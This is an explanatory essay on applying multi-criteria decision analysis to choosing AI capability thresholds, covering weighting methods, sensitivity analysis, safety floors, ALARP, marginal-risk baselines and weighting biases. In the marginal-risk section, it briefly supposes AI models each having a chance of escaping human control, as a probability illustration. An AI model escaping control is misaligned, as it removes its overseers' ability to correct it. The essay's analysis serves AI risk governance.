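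Sources disagree on whether to include cost in the sum. The Department for Communities and Local Government includes price as a weighted criterion in its main example, the choice of a toaster. The Government Analysis Function wants analysts to leave cost out, add up the benefits, and then compare the total benefit with the cost in money. Without cost, the three thresholds total 63.9, 72.2 and 27.8. The middle threshold offers more benefit than the early one at lower cost, so the company can rule out the early one. It still has to decide whether the middle threshold's 44-point advantage over the late one justifies the extra expense. That seems a better question for executives than how many points low cost deserves, because they can answer it by looking at a budget.

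The UK government also restricts how officials use MCDA in public spending decisions. They may use it to narrow down a long list of options but must choose from the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis, according to the Treasury's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*. AI companies are not bound by this rule, and they would struggle to put a credible price on the harm from a pandemic. But anyone who cites British practice in support of MCDA should know that this guidance does not allow officials to make the final choice with it.

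### When the scores can be added

A weighted sum assumes that the trade-offs people would make between some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others, a condition decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. The standard theorem, given in Smith and Dyer's *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021), is that with three or more criteria, an additive value function exists if and only if every subset of the criteria is preferentially independent of the rest. Keeney and Raiffa developed practical procedures around this condition in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the first complete account of MCDA.

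The company can test whether this condition holds. The facilitator asks how much legitimate use people would give up to raise harm avoided from 70 to 100, first with cost at its best level and then with cost at its worst. If the answers differ, the condition fails. The facilitator repeats the test with other pairs. A quicker check is to ask people whether they can score the options on one criterion without knowing the scores on the others. The Government Analysis Function tells facilitators to take it seriously when someone hesitates and says "it depends".

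In the example, the value of harm avoided seems to depend on reliable measurement, because a threshold that would prevent a great deal of harm is worth little if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The simplest remedy is to combine the two criteria by having experts estimate how much harm each threshold would prevent, given the errors the tests are likely to make. If the company dropped the separate measurement criterion and the other scores stayed the same, the totals would be 58.8, 64.7 and 41.2. The middle threshold would still win, but its lead over the early one would fall from 12.5 points to about 6. Where criteria can't be combined, analysts can use a formula that multiplies scores as well as adding them, though it is harder to follow.

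British guidance is inconsistent about what independence means. The Treasury's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* requires that performance on one criterion not directly influence performance on another. By that standard, harm avoided and legitimate use could hardly both be criteria, since starting safeguards earlier affects both. The Department for Communities and Local Government accepts causal links between criteria as long as people's preferences are independent. For example, luxurious cars cost more, but buyers can say how much they like an interior without knowing the price. The theorem supports this more permissive rule because it concerns only preferences.

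Smith and Dyer warn that although preferential independence guarantees that an additive function exists, the usual 0–100 questions may not recover it. When people say that a level is halfway between worst and best, they are usually judging the strength of their preference on that criterion alone. Using those judgements in a sum requires two further assumptions. Difference independence means that an improvement on one criterion feels equally large whatever the levels of the others. Difference consistency means that the judgements of strength agree with what people would choose.

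One example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length and by a term for annual consumption. This person's preferences are mutually independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a valid sum. But if an analyst asks for the midpoint of a quality scale that runs from 0.2 to 1, the natural answer is 0.6, while the correct midpoint for the additive function is about 0.45. Adding scores based on such natural answers can rank the options in the wrong order.

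The correct question is at what middle level the person would give up as much of some other criterion to get from worst to middle as from middle to best. Smith and Dyer admit that this is very hard to answer. Some economists distrust judgements of strength of preference altogether because they don't correspond to any choice. Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him for one, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". A sensible compromise for a company setting a threshold would be to use the easy questions and then check a few of the implied trade-offs. If the scores and weights imply that the group would accept a certain loss of legitimate use to prevent a certain number of deaths, the facilitator can ask whether the group really would.

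### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis shows how far the inputs can change before a different option wins. In the example, let the harm weight be w and divide the remainder among the other criteria in their original proportions of 5 to 3 to 2. The totals become:

early = 15 + 85w

middle = 70

late = 70 − 70w

The middle threshold's total stays at 70 because it scores 70 on harm avoided and averages 70 on the other three criteria. The early threshold overtakes it when w passes 55/85, or about .647. At the original weight of .50, the group values the full improvement in harm avoided as much as the other three improvements together, whereas at .647 it would value it about 1.8 times as much.

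A product manager who wants a harm weight of .40 and a biosecurity lead who wants .60 would therefore choose the same threshold, provided they agree on the scores and on how the other criteria compare. They can stop arguing about the harm weight and discuss something that could change the result. But the calculation doesn't show that .50 is the right weight or that .65 is extreme, and someone concerned mainly about pandemics might think .80 was obvious. The middle threshold also may not be safe enough even though it wins, because the formula contains no limit on harm. A company that wants a limit has to add a floor.

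The test also varies only the harm weight. The late threshold loses to the middle one at every harm weight above zero, but it wins if the company instead raises the weight on legitimate use above .60 and keeps the other weights in the same proportion to one another.

Scores need to be tested the same way. With the original weights, the middle threshold stays ahead of the early one unless its harm score falls from 70 to below 45. But smaller changes can alter the result when combined. Raising the harm weight to .60 or lowering that harm score to 55 doesn't change the winner, but doing both puts the early threshold ahead by 66 to 61. Analysts therefore vary one input at a time to find the important ones, then vary those together. They can also give each uncertain input a probability distribution and have a computer calculate how often each option wins.

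In an example from the Treasury's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. When the weight on the second criterion rises from 50 to 60 percent and the weights on two others fall by 5 percentage points each, C wins by 83 to 82.5. The guidance lists one of C's scores as 40 in an early table and 80 in the later ones, apparently by mistake. With 40, A would have won under both sets of weights, so a single wrong entry matters more than the disagreement about weights that the example is meant to illustrate.

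The Department for Communities and Local Government describes MCDA results as "remarkably insensitive" to many scores and weights. It explains that scores on many criteria tend to rise and fall together, so moving weight between them changes little, and that a change to one score is often too small to affect the total. This is less reassuring for capability thresholds because the main criteria conflict. The early threshold scores best on harm and worst on legitimate use, so shifting weight between these criteria can easily change which threshold ranks first.

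### Other ways to obtain weights

The simplest alternative to swing weighting is to divide 100 points among the criteria directly, as the family buying the toaster does. This is valid if people think about the improvements when they assign the points, but the procedure includes no reminder to do so.

A group that can't agree on numbers may still agree on an order. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, set out two simple versions of MCDA, one of which uses swing weights and the other only a ranking of the swings. With n criteria, the ranking method gives the criterion in position j a weight of

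w = (1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

Averaging all the sets of weights consistent with the ranking gives .52, .27, .15 and .06 for four criteria. With these weights, the three thresholds total 59.4, 70.4 and 33.3, almost the same as before. In simulations, this method led to the best option 75 to 85 percent of the time, and otherwise to one that was on average only 2 percent worse. The company in the example could have skipped the argument over whether legitimate use deserves 50 points or 40. But the method always gives the first of four criteria a weight of .52, even if someone thinks harm avoided should count for .80.

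In a trade-off question, people adjust one option until they consider it as good as another. The facilitator might describe one threshold that is worst on harm avoided and best on legitimate use, and a second that is worst on legitimate use, then ask how much harm the second must avoid for the two to be equally good. If the answer is a level that scores 50 out of 100, half the harm scale is worth the whole legitimate-use scale, so harm avoided gets twice the weight. People have to state in deaths and lost research what they would sacrifice, and their answers correspond to choices they could face. The questions are slow and often uncomfortable to answer. A company could use them to check its two or three largest swing weights.

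In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare two items at a time instead of giving each a numerical rating. They first compare the importance of each pair of criteria, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is overwhelmingly more important). Four criteria require six comparisons. A computer finds the weights that best fit the answers, and people then compare the options in the same way on each criterion. Most users find the questions easy, and they answer more of them than are needed to calculate the weights, which reveals contradictions in their answers.

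AHP's scale can cause contradictions, though. In an example from the Department for Communities and Local Government, one criterion is 5 times as important as a second, which is 3 times as important as a third. To be consistent, the first would have to be 15 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at 9. Standard AHP is also prone to the same error as asking about importance in general, because people usually compare the criteria before anyone has defined the best and worst levels.

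The most serious dispute concerns rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose harm avoided and legitimate use each carry half the weight. The early threshold is 3 times as good as the middle one on harm avoided, and the middle one is 4 times as good on legitimate use. Standard AHP converts these ratios into shares that add up to 1 on each criterion. The early threshold gets .75 and .20, for a total of .475, and the middle one gets .25 and .80, for a total of .525.

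Now a colleague proposes a reworded version of the middle threshold that is identical in effect. With three options to compare, the early threshold's shares become .60 and .11, and each version of the middle threshold gets .20 and .44. The early threshold wins by .356 to .322 because the two versions split the credit, much as two similar candidates split a vote. This could easily happen in practice, since companies that often revise their thresholds will have many near-duplicates to compare.

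Valerie Belton and Tony Gear reported the problem in 1983. They proposed dividing each option's score by the best score on the criterion instead of by the sum, which stops the copy from affecting the result. Saaty and Luis Vargas defended the original method the following year. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018) identifies this exchange as the start of the debate. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called AHP's rankings "arbitrary" and blamed the assumption that people can weight the criteria without reference to the options. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) also concluded that the remedy lies in the weights, which have to change when the scores are rescaled. The company that dropped its late threshold needed to change its weights for the same reason.

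Defenders of AHP reply that a new option should sometimes change the order, for instance when part of an option's appeal is its scarcity. Scarcity may add to the appeal of a painting or a job candidate, but it does not make a capability threshold better. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal does not invalidate AHP but makes it necessary to identify where the method is suitable. On that view, standard AHP is a poor choice for comparing thresholds. Its paired questions are still useful if the analyst defines the scales first and asks about swings.

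MACBETH, developed by Bana e Costa and Vansnick, combines paired questions with swing weights. People describe the difference between two options, or between two swings, as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software then looks for 0–100 scores that fit all the answers, and if there are none, it helps people revise their answers. The group then adjusts the scores by hand. This suits experts who can say that a difference is strong but are reluctant to call it 65 points. However, many sets of scores can fit the same answers, and the software chooses one of them, so a company that published MACBETH weights would need to publish the verbal judgements too.

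## Should benefits be allowed to outweigh catastrophic risk?

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, which means a large enough gain on some criteria makes up for a loss on another. In the worked example, the full range of harm avoided covers 1,000 deaths and has a weight of .50, while the full range of legitimate use has a weight of .25. With a straight-line value function, those weights imply that the company would accept 500 more deaths to raise legitimate use from its worst level to its best.

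The company never had to act on that exchange rate, because the middle threshold did reasonably well on everything. If the middle threshold is removed and the scales stay the same, the early threshold totals 15 + 85w and the late one 70 − 70w, where w is the harm weight. The late threshold therefore wins when w is below 55/155, or about .355. At .35 it wins by 45.5 to 44.75. The company would then choose the option it expects to result in 1,000 more deaths, because that option preserves more research and costs less.

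A defender of the weighted sum would say that this is the right answer for anyone who holds those weights, and that anyone appalled by it should give harm more weight. With harm at its original weight of .50, the early threshold wins easily. But the result then depends on a weight that a few persuasive colleagues could argue down, and the formula contains no point at which the company has to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also compensatory, though it involves no arithmetic. Anthropic aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", and must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks.

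### Floors and strict priority

The simplest way to limit how far benefits can compensate for risk is to set a floor that every option must meet before it is scored. If the company requires a threshold to prevent at least 600 more deaths than the late one would, the late threshold is excluded whatever the weights, and the company uses the weighted sum to choose between the other two. The floor has to be in deaths or probabilities because scores are relative to the other options, so the least reckless of three reckless thresholds would still score 100 on harm avoided.

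A floor protects the company if it gets the weights wrong. The company can also publish the floor before anyone knows which options will pass, and an outsider can check one number more easily than a whole model.

Critics reply that a floor only hides the trade-off. Suppose the company requires a threshold to prevent at least 700 deaths, which the middle threshold just does, and then raises the floor to 710. The middle threshold now fails, and the company must adopt the early one. That prevents 300 more deaths, but by the group's own weights the lost research, weaker measurement and extra cost are as bad as 550 deaths. The group may have a good reason for choosing 710, but "safety comes first" isn't one, since it would justify 720 equally well. Taken literally, it would justify requiring zero risk, which would forbid every useful model, because someone could misuse any of them.

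This criticism is correct, but it doesn't refute the case for floors. A company has to make the trade-off at some point, and by setting a floor, it does so before a finished product is waiting for release.

Strict priority for safety, which theorists call a lexicographic rule, goes further. It ranks options by harm avoided and uses the other criteria only to break ties. The rule is appealing because it never lets any number of small conveniences outweigh a catastrophe. In the example, it selects the early threshold without needing any weights. But estimates of harm almost never tie, so the other criteria would almost never count. An option that prevented one more death in a thousand would win even if it ended most legitimate research. An even earlier threshold is also nearly always possible, so the rule leads towards requiring full safeguards on every model, or having no models at all.

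Treating close estimates as ties can leave no best option. Suppose harm avoided takes priority over legitimate use, but differences of less than 10 points don't count. Three thresholds score 100, 94 and 88 on harm avoided and 0, 50 and 100 on legitimate use. The second beats the first on legitimate use, and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third on harm avoided, so each threshold loses to another.

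### Vetoes in ELECTRE TRI

Bernard Roy and his colleagues in France began developing the ELECTRE methods in the 1960s as an alternative to adding up scores. ELECTRE TRI, a version from the 1990s, sorts options into ordered classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. It compares each option with a boundary profile, an imaginary option that only just qualifies for the higher class.

Each criterion has a share of the vote, k, and the shares add up to 1. A criterion's agreement, c, is 1 if the option reaches the boundary or misses it by a negligible margin. It falls to 0 as the shortfall grows to a second, larger margin. The total support for the option is

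C = Σ k × c

A criterion can also oppose the option. Its opposition, d, is 0 until the shortfall passes the second margin, and rises to 1 when the shortfall reaches the veto level. For each criterion where d is greater than C, the method multiplies the support by

(1 − d) / (1 − C)

so a full veto reduces the support to zero. The option enters the higher class if the remaining support is at least λ, a pass mark between .5 and 1.

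Suppose the boundary is 50 on harm avoided and 40 on the other three criteria. Each criterion has an equal vote, both margins are zero, and λ is .5. The late threshold reaches the boundary on two of the four criteria, legitimate use and cost, so its support is .5 and it qualifies. If the company adds a veto for any option 30 or more points short on harm avoided, the late threshold fails because it is 50 points short. The early and middle thresholds still qualify, and the company needs another rule to choose between them.

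The votes limit compensation even without a veto, because a score of 100 on legitimate use earns no more support than a score of 40. The method doesn't require anyone to say how many deaths a research programme is worth. It also suits sorting AI models, which arrive one at a time, because adding a model never changes the class of another. A company could rule that no model scoring above 85 on any dangerous ability qualifies for standard safeguards. The model that scored 90 on planning and troubleshooting but 0 on obtaining materials would then need stronger safeguards, whatever its average.

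The main difficulty is the number of settings. With four criteria and one boundary, the group may have to supply 21 numbers, five for each criterion (a boundary level, a vote, two margins and a veto level) plus λ. People can discuss whether they would give up a line of research to prevent 500 deaths, but few have a view on whether λ should be .6 or .7. The sorting rule also has a less cautious version, which can put an option with very mixed scores in a different class. The veto level is itself a floor, so setting it involves the same trade-off.

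### Expected utility with a penalty for catastrophe

Expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the late threshold brings $1 billion a year more in benefits than the early one, but raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. The early threshold has the higher expected utility if the catastrophe would do more than about $11 trillion of damage, which is $1 billion divided by the added probability of 9 in 100,000.

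To make the penalty more severe, an analyst can give large disasters more than proportional weight, for instance by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. One event that kills a million people then counts about 16 times as much as a million separate deaths. An analyst might do this because a society can recover from many small losses more easily than from one enormous one.

Expected utility handles small probabilities better than the other rules. Strict priority lets a one-in-a-billion difference in risk decide between options, and a floor treats an option just inside the limit the same as one far inside it. But expected utility multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would cause, and these are the two numbers analysts know least about. If the added probability were ten times smaller, the break-even damage would be about $111 trillion, roughly a year's output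 of the world economy.

An infinite penalty for catastrophe would stop benefits from outweighing it, but every option with any chance of catastrophe would then be infinitely bad, so the early and late thresholds would tie. A finite penalty avoids the tie, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh it.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries combine a fixed limit with a judgement about costs. In aviation, the limit for each type of catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour, and an airline can't exceed it by showing that a route is valuable. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, this allows a given type of failure about once in 20 years. European guidance traces the figure to accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with aircraft systems responsible for a tenth. Regulators then assumed,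 as a convenient round number, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the rate for aircraft systems by 100.

British nuclear regulation uses two limits, which Koessler and colleagues cite as a possible model for AI. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, a measure that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 3 in 100,000 saves an average of $300,000 a year. If it cost $600,000 a year, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but a regulator who requires spending up to three times the benefit would insist on it.

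A company could treat capability thresholds the same way. It would reject candidates that leave too much risk and choose among those below the lower limit on other grounds. For candidates between the limits, it would give extra weight to safety. If it tripled the points for harm avoided in the worked example from 100 to 300, the early threshold would outscore the middle one by 78.75 to 70.

The nuclear figures don't transfer to AI, because they limit one person's risk from one plant. If AI exposed each of eight billion people to a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. A limit for AI would have to apply to the probability of the catastrophe, and to the risk that remains after safeguards. Capability thresholds don't set such a limit today. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity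 in September 2026, which led to stronger safeguards for its release.

### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

Koessler and colleagues' three trade-offs call for different rules. A weighted sum or expected utility is best for weighing harms against benefits, because people using either must state how much benefit would justify a given harm. If an early threshold prevented 1,000 deaths from misuse but delayed a vaccine that would have saved 2,000 people, giving strict priority to preventing misuse would mean adopting the threshold, even though it would lead to 1,000 more deaths overall. This is a reason to reserve floors for disasters from which a society might not recover.

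A similar question arises when a model poses several risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from traditional risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which one risk is acceptable if risk is reduced by at least as much elsewhere. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. If each catastrophic risk had its own floor, failing any one of them would make the model unacceptable, so a company couldn't offset a greater danger of biological attack by reducing fraud.

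The ALARP approach deals best with the cost of safeguards. Risk above the upper limit must be reduced whatever the cost, while below that limit cost counts, but less than the safety gained. Plain cost-benefit analysis doesn't favor safety in this way, and Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

None of the rules can correct a bad estimate, but uncertainty affects each one differently. A company using a floor must decide which estimate has to meet it. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a central estimate of 2 in 100,000 passes, but the top of the plausible range might be 2 in 10,000, which would fail. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to cover weak testing, later improvements in a model's abilities and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies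 often leave out this margin.

Expected utility averages the risk estimates, so the highest ones dominate. If two equally credible experts put the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 2,000, almost the same as if the first expert had said zero. Whether the higher estimate should dominate depends on why the experts disagree, which the average doesn't show. For catastrophic risks, it is easier to defend first excluding options that fail a safety floor with an explicit margin, then comparing the rest with a weighted sum.

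### Absolute risk and risk relative to competitors

All these rules require an estimate of harm, which depends on what the company compares its model with. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm, and marginal risk is the increase over some baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase. They want the increase stated in absolute numbers, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

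Most of the dispute concerns the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines, a world with only 2023-level technology and one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds developers inconsistent about which they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models.

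OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Before doing so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the clause may not last.

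One reasonable argument for comparing risks this way is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, blocking the same requests elsewhere may frustrate researchers and stop few attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheaply available. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its unconditional safety commitment in February 2026, arguing that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers.

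But a company that relies on this argument needs to know that the rival model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Even with good information, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents such as harmful health advice also become more common as more people are exposed.

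For some dangers, a competitor's risk hardly reduces the risk a developer adds. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 percent, so the second model adds almost its full risk. Its marginal risk becomes much smaller only when the existing risk is already very high. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers who each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The third raises the total risk from 96 to 99.2 percent, and could report that it added only 3.2 percentage points.

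Small increases in risk also accumulate. If every new model may be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one available, the permitted risk grows 2.6-fold after ten models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth. It adds that developers can withdraw a model they host but can't recall open weights, so a baseline that includes open-weight models may never fall.

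Basing safety standards on what others do doesn't have to lower them. A European transport principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which prevents safety from declining. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is markedly better and that it could adopt at comparable cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

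The baseline also determines whether a floor can work. If the floor limits the total risk from all AI, one reckless competitor can make every option fail, including releasing nothing. If it limits the increase in risk over competitors' models, it loosens whenever a competitor releases a riskier one. A limit on the company's own contribution, measured from a fixed date, avoids both problems. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons already uses a fixed comparison, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A company might still exceed such a limit because a competitor was about to create more risk, but it would have to call that an exception and defend it.

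## How far can the weights be trusted?

Once a company has excluded the thresholds that fail its safety floor, the weights determine which of the rest it adopts. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have found that people's weights depend on things that should make no difference, such as how many parts a criterion is divided into and which question comes first. In most of their experiments, students answered questions about everyday choices. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with people setting AI thresholds. These people would know their subject better than the students did, but they would have to answer the same kinds of questions.

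Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) provide the broadest evidence from real decisions in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* They collected 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy cases in 25 countries to check whether the patterns found in laboratories also appeared there. They picked the cases by hand, including 14 Finnish and Swiss ones they already knew, so their percentages may not hold for MCDA in general.

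### Insensitivity to the range of outcomes

A criterion's swing weight should change whenever the distance between the worst and best options on that criterion changes. Suppose new vaccines halve the expected deaths under every threshold in the worked example. The early threshold now prevents 500 more deaths than the late one, down from 1,000. It still scores 100 on harm avoided, so the group has to adjust the weight. It should cut harm avoided from 100 points to 50, which lowers the weight from .50 to .33. The late threshold then overtakes the early one for second place, by 46.7 to 43.3. If the group leaves the points at 100, the early threshold stays second. The middle threshold wins either way, so the mistake matters only if the company later has to drop the middle threshold.

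Failing to adjust the weights could matter more when the range increases. If new evidence doubled the expected deaths, harm avoided should get 200 points and the early threshold should win by 71.7 to 70. A group that kept the weight at 100 points would still choose the middle threshold, by a seemingly comfortable 12.5 points. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) notes that changing the scoring scales while holding the weights constant can change the ranking. This will come up often for AI, because each new model may force analysts to revise their estimates of harm.

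Experiments show that people adjust their weights too little when the range of the alternatives changes, and sometimes not at all. In a 1976 experiment described in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), college students judged other students' performance from their mid-term and final exam grades. Varying the range of the grades had no effect on the weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) tested for the effect directly in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* and found that the weights barely changed.

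Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured the shortfall with an index that equals 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them. Monat gives their results as .17 to .75, with a mean of .34. The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. The index was .12 when people simply rated importance, .62 with swing weights, and between .63 and .78 with trade-off questions. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that AHP weights and direct ratings both responded significantly less than swing and trade-off weights.

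In Fischer's explanation, people take the range into account when a question makes them compare a difference on one criterion with a difference on another. Otherwise they rely on an existing view of how much safety or money matters. Six experiments by Beattie and Baron fit this explanation. In five, the range had no effect on the weights. In the sixth, people judged leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales that they couldn't relate to anything they knew, and they adjusted their weights substantially to the range. Deaths are the opposite case, because almost everyone already has a view of how much they matter.

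Even the better methods may pick the wrong threshold. If the expected deaths doubled, the points for harm avoided should rise from 100 to 200. If the index is the share of this change that people make, a group using swing weights would raise the points only to 162, and a group doing as well as the best of Fischer's trade-off results would raise them to 178. The early threshold should win, but the middle one would still beat it in both cases, by 70 to 67.6 and 70 to 69.4.

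Monat shows how this can produce an absurd choice. A buyer compares three cars priced at $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900 and gives price a weight of .7. The cheapest car is worse than the most expensive one in fuel economy, performance and style. But because the price scale runs from the worst price to the best, the $200 difference counts as the full 10 points, and the cheapest car wins by 7.0 to 3.0. Fully corrected weights reverse the order. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of .62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. The error does the most harm when the options hardly differ on a criterion that people care about strongly.

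Marttunen and colleagues could not test for this bias in their real cases, because that would have required the same people to weight two different ranges. They describe a wind-farm study in which one stakeholder gave one extra point of public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment cost. The stakeholder may have meant this, but anyone reviewing the analysis would want to know whether they had considered the €117 million or only the word "cost".

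### Splitting a criterion into parts

Dividing a criterion into parts tends to increase its total weight, an effect known as splitting bias. Suppose the company splits harm avoided into three criteria, for deaths from toxins, bacteria and viruses. If the three thresholds score the same on each part as they did on the whole, the parts should share the original 100 points. If people instead give each part 70 points, harm avoided gets 210 of the 310 total points. Its weight rises from .50 to about .68, and the early threshold wins by 72.6 to 70.

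One cause is insensitivity to range. The original criterion covered 1,000 deaths, so each of its three parts covers about 333 on average. People who react more to the idea of mass death than to the number will give each part nearly as much weight as they gave the whole.

Researchers have tested for the bias in two ways. In 1988, Borcherding and von Winterfeldt gave different people different versions of a list, with some criteria split in one version and whole in another. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, had participants, including local residents and students, weight more than one version, using a real dispute over the regulation of a lake and river system. The split and unsplit weights differed in all five splitting experiments that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed.

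The bias would have to be large to change the winner in the worked example. The three parts would need an average of more than 61 points each, whereas 33 would match the group's original judgement. But a smaller bias could still change the winner in combination with other errors. The conditions for the bias are also likely to arise, because a safety team can list many ways a model might help an attacker but may describe legitimate use in a single line.

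Most groups use hierarchical weighting, in which they first divide the weight among a few main criteria and then divide each criterion's share among its parts. Marttunen and colleagues had only one reported case of a group weighting a flat list instead, so they could not check for splitting bias in flat lists. They did find what they call an asymmetry bias, in which each part of a criterion with many parts gets less weight than each part of a criterion with few. In 71 percent of 103 sets of weights, the average part of the criterion with the fewest parts got more weight than the average part of the criterion with the most. In about a third of the sets, these two criteria had roughly equal total weights, however many parts they contained.

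Some of this may be sensible, since an analyst might give a criterion its own branch because everyone agrees it is important. However, Marttunen and colleagues also looked at 20 sets in which the most important single criterion was not in the branch with the highest weight. In 17 of them, it was in the smallest branch, as one would expect if a criterion can rank first because it shares its branch with few others.

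The two biases push in opposite directions, so a company can't correct for them without knowing how the group assigned its weights. If harm avoided is split into three parts and there are three other criteria, equal weights would give harm a total of .50 on a flat list of all six, but .25 in a hierarchy with four main criteria. The early threshold ranks second with the flat list and last with the hierarchy, although both contain the same criteria.

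### The pull towards equal weights

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose that people begin by dividing the weight equally within each group of criteria and then adjust towards what they really think. They tend to stop too soon, which leaves their weights too close together. This tendency, called equalising bias, would help to explain why dividing a criterion on a flat list adds to its total weight, since every new part begins with an equal share.

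In the worked example, fully equal weights would reduce the weight on harm avoided from .50 to .25. The middle threshold would still score highest, at 70, so even this extreme version of the bias would not change the company's choice. But the early threshold would fall to 37.5, behind the late one at 50, so the company would get its second choice wrong.

*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) compared five weighting methods among 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. Swing weighting and direct division of points produced more equalising bias than AHP and the best-worst method, in which people compare every criterion with the most and least important ones. Hierarchical weighting reduced the bias in all five methods, although it also exposes a group to asymmetry bias.

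Marttunen and colleagues found no equalising bias in their real cases. In 96 sets of weights on two to four main criteria, the lowest weight averaged .15 and the highest .43, and only 5 percent of the sets came close to equality. They suggest that people who care about a decision may be less likely to divide the weight evenly than students facing a hypothetical one. These results are good evidence that people don't commonly give every criterion the same weight. They are weaker evidence against Jacobi and Hobbs, because someone who thought one criterion ten times as important as another but reported a ratio of three would still give clearly unequal weights.

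Long lists can also give minor criteria too much combined weight. In hierarchies with more than 15 criteria at the lowest level, 71 percent of those criteria had weights of .05 or less. In three of the cases, the five to eight least important criteria together had as much weight as the most important one. The participants may have wanted this, but they may never have compared that group directly with the top criterion. A company with a long list should ask whether its minor conveniences together deserve as much weight as preventing a pandemic.

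### Starting points and differences between methods

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers, and weighting methods start from different numbers. Swing weighting gives the most important criterion 100 points and works down, while SMART, a simpler rating method that Ward Edwards introduced in 1977, gives the least important criterion 10 points and works up. In an experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, one participant gave the same three criteria 100, 90 and 70 points with swing weighting and 40, 20 and 10 with SMART. The top weight was .38 with swing weighting and .57 with SMART.

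Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, tested this systematically. They asked 146 students in Tehran, all familiar with MCDA, to weight cost, time, environmental effects and comfort for a journey across the city. Each student used SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method in random order. For the 84 students whose most and least important criteria were the same under all three, the average weights were:

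| Criterion, by rank | SMART | Swing | Best-worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most important | .425 | .367 | .555 |
| Second | .304 | .292 | .240 |
| Third | .207 | .222 | .144 |
| Least important | .065 | .119 | .061 |

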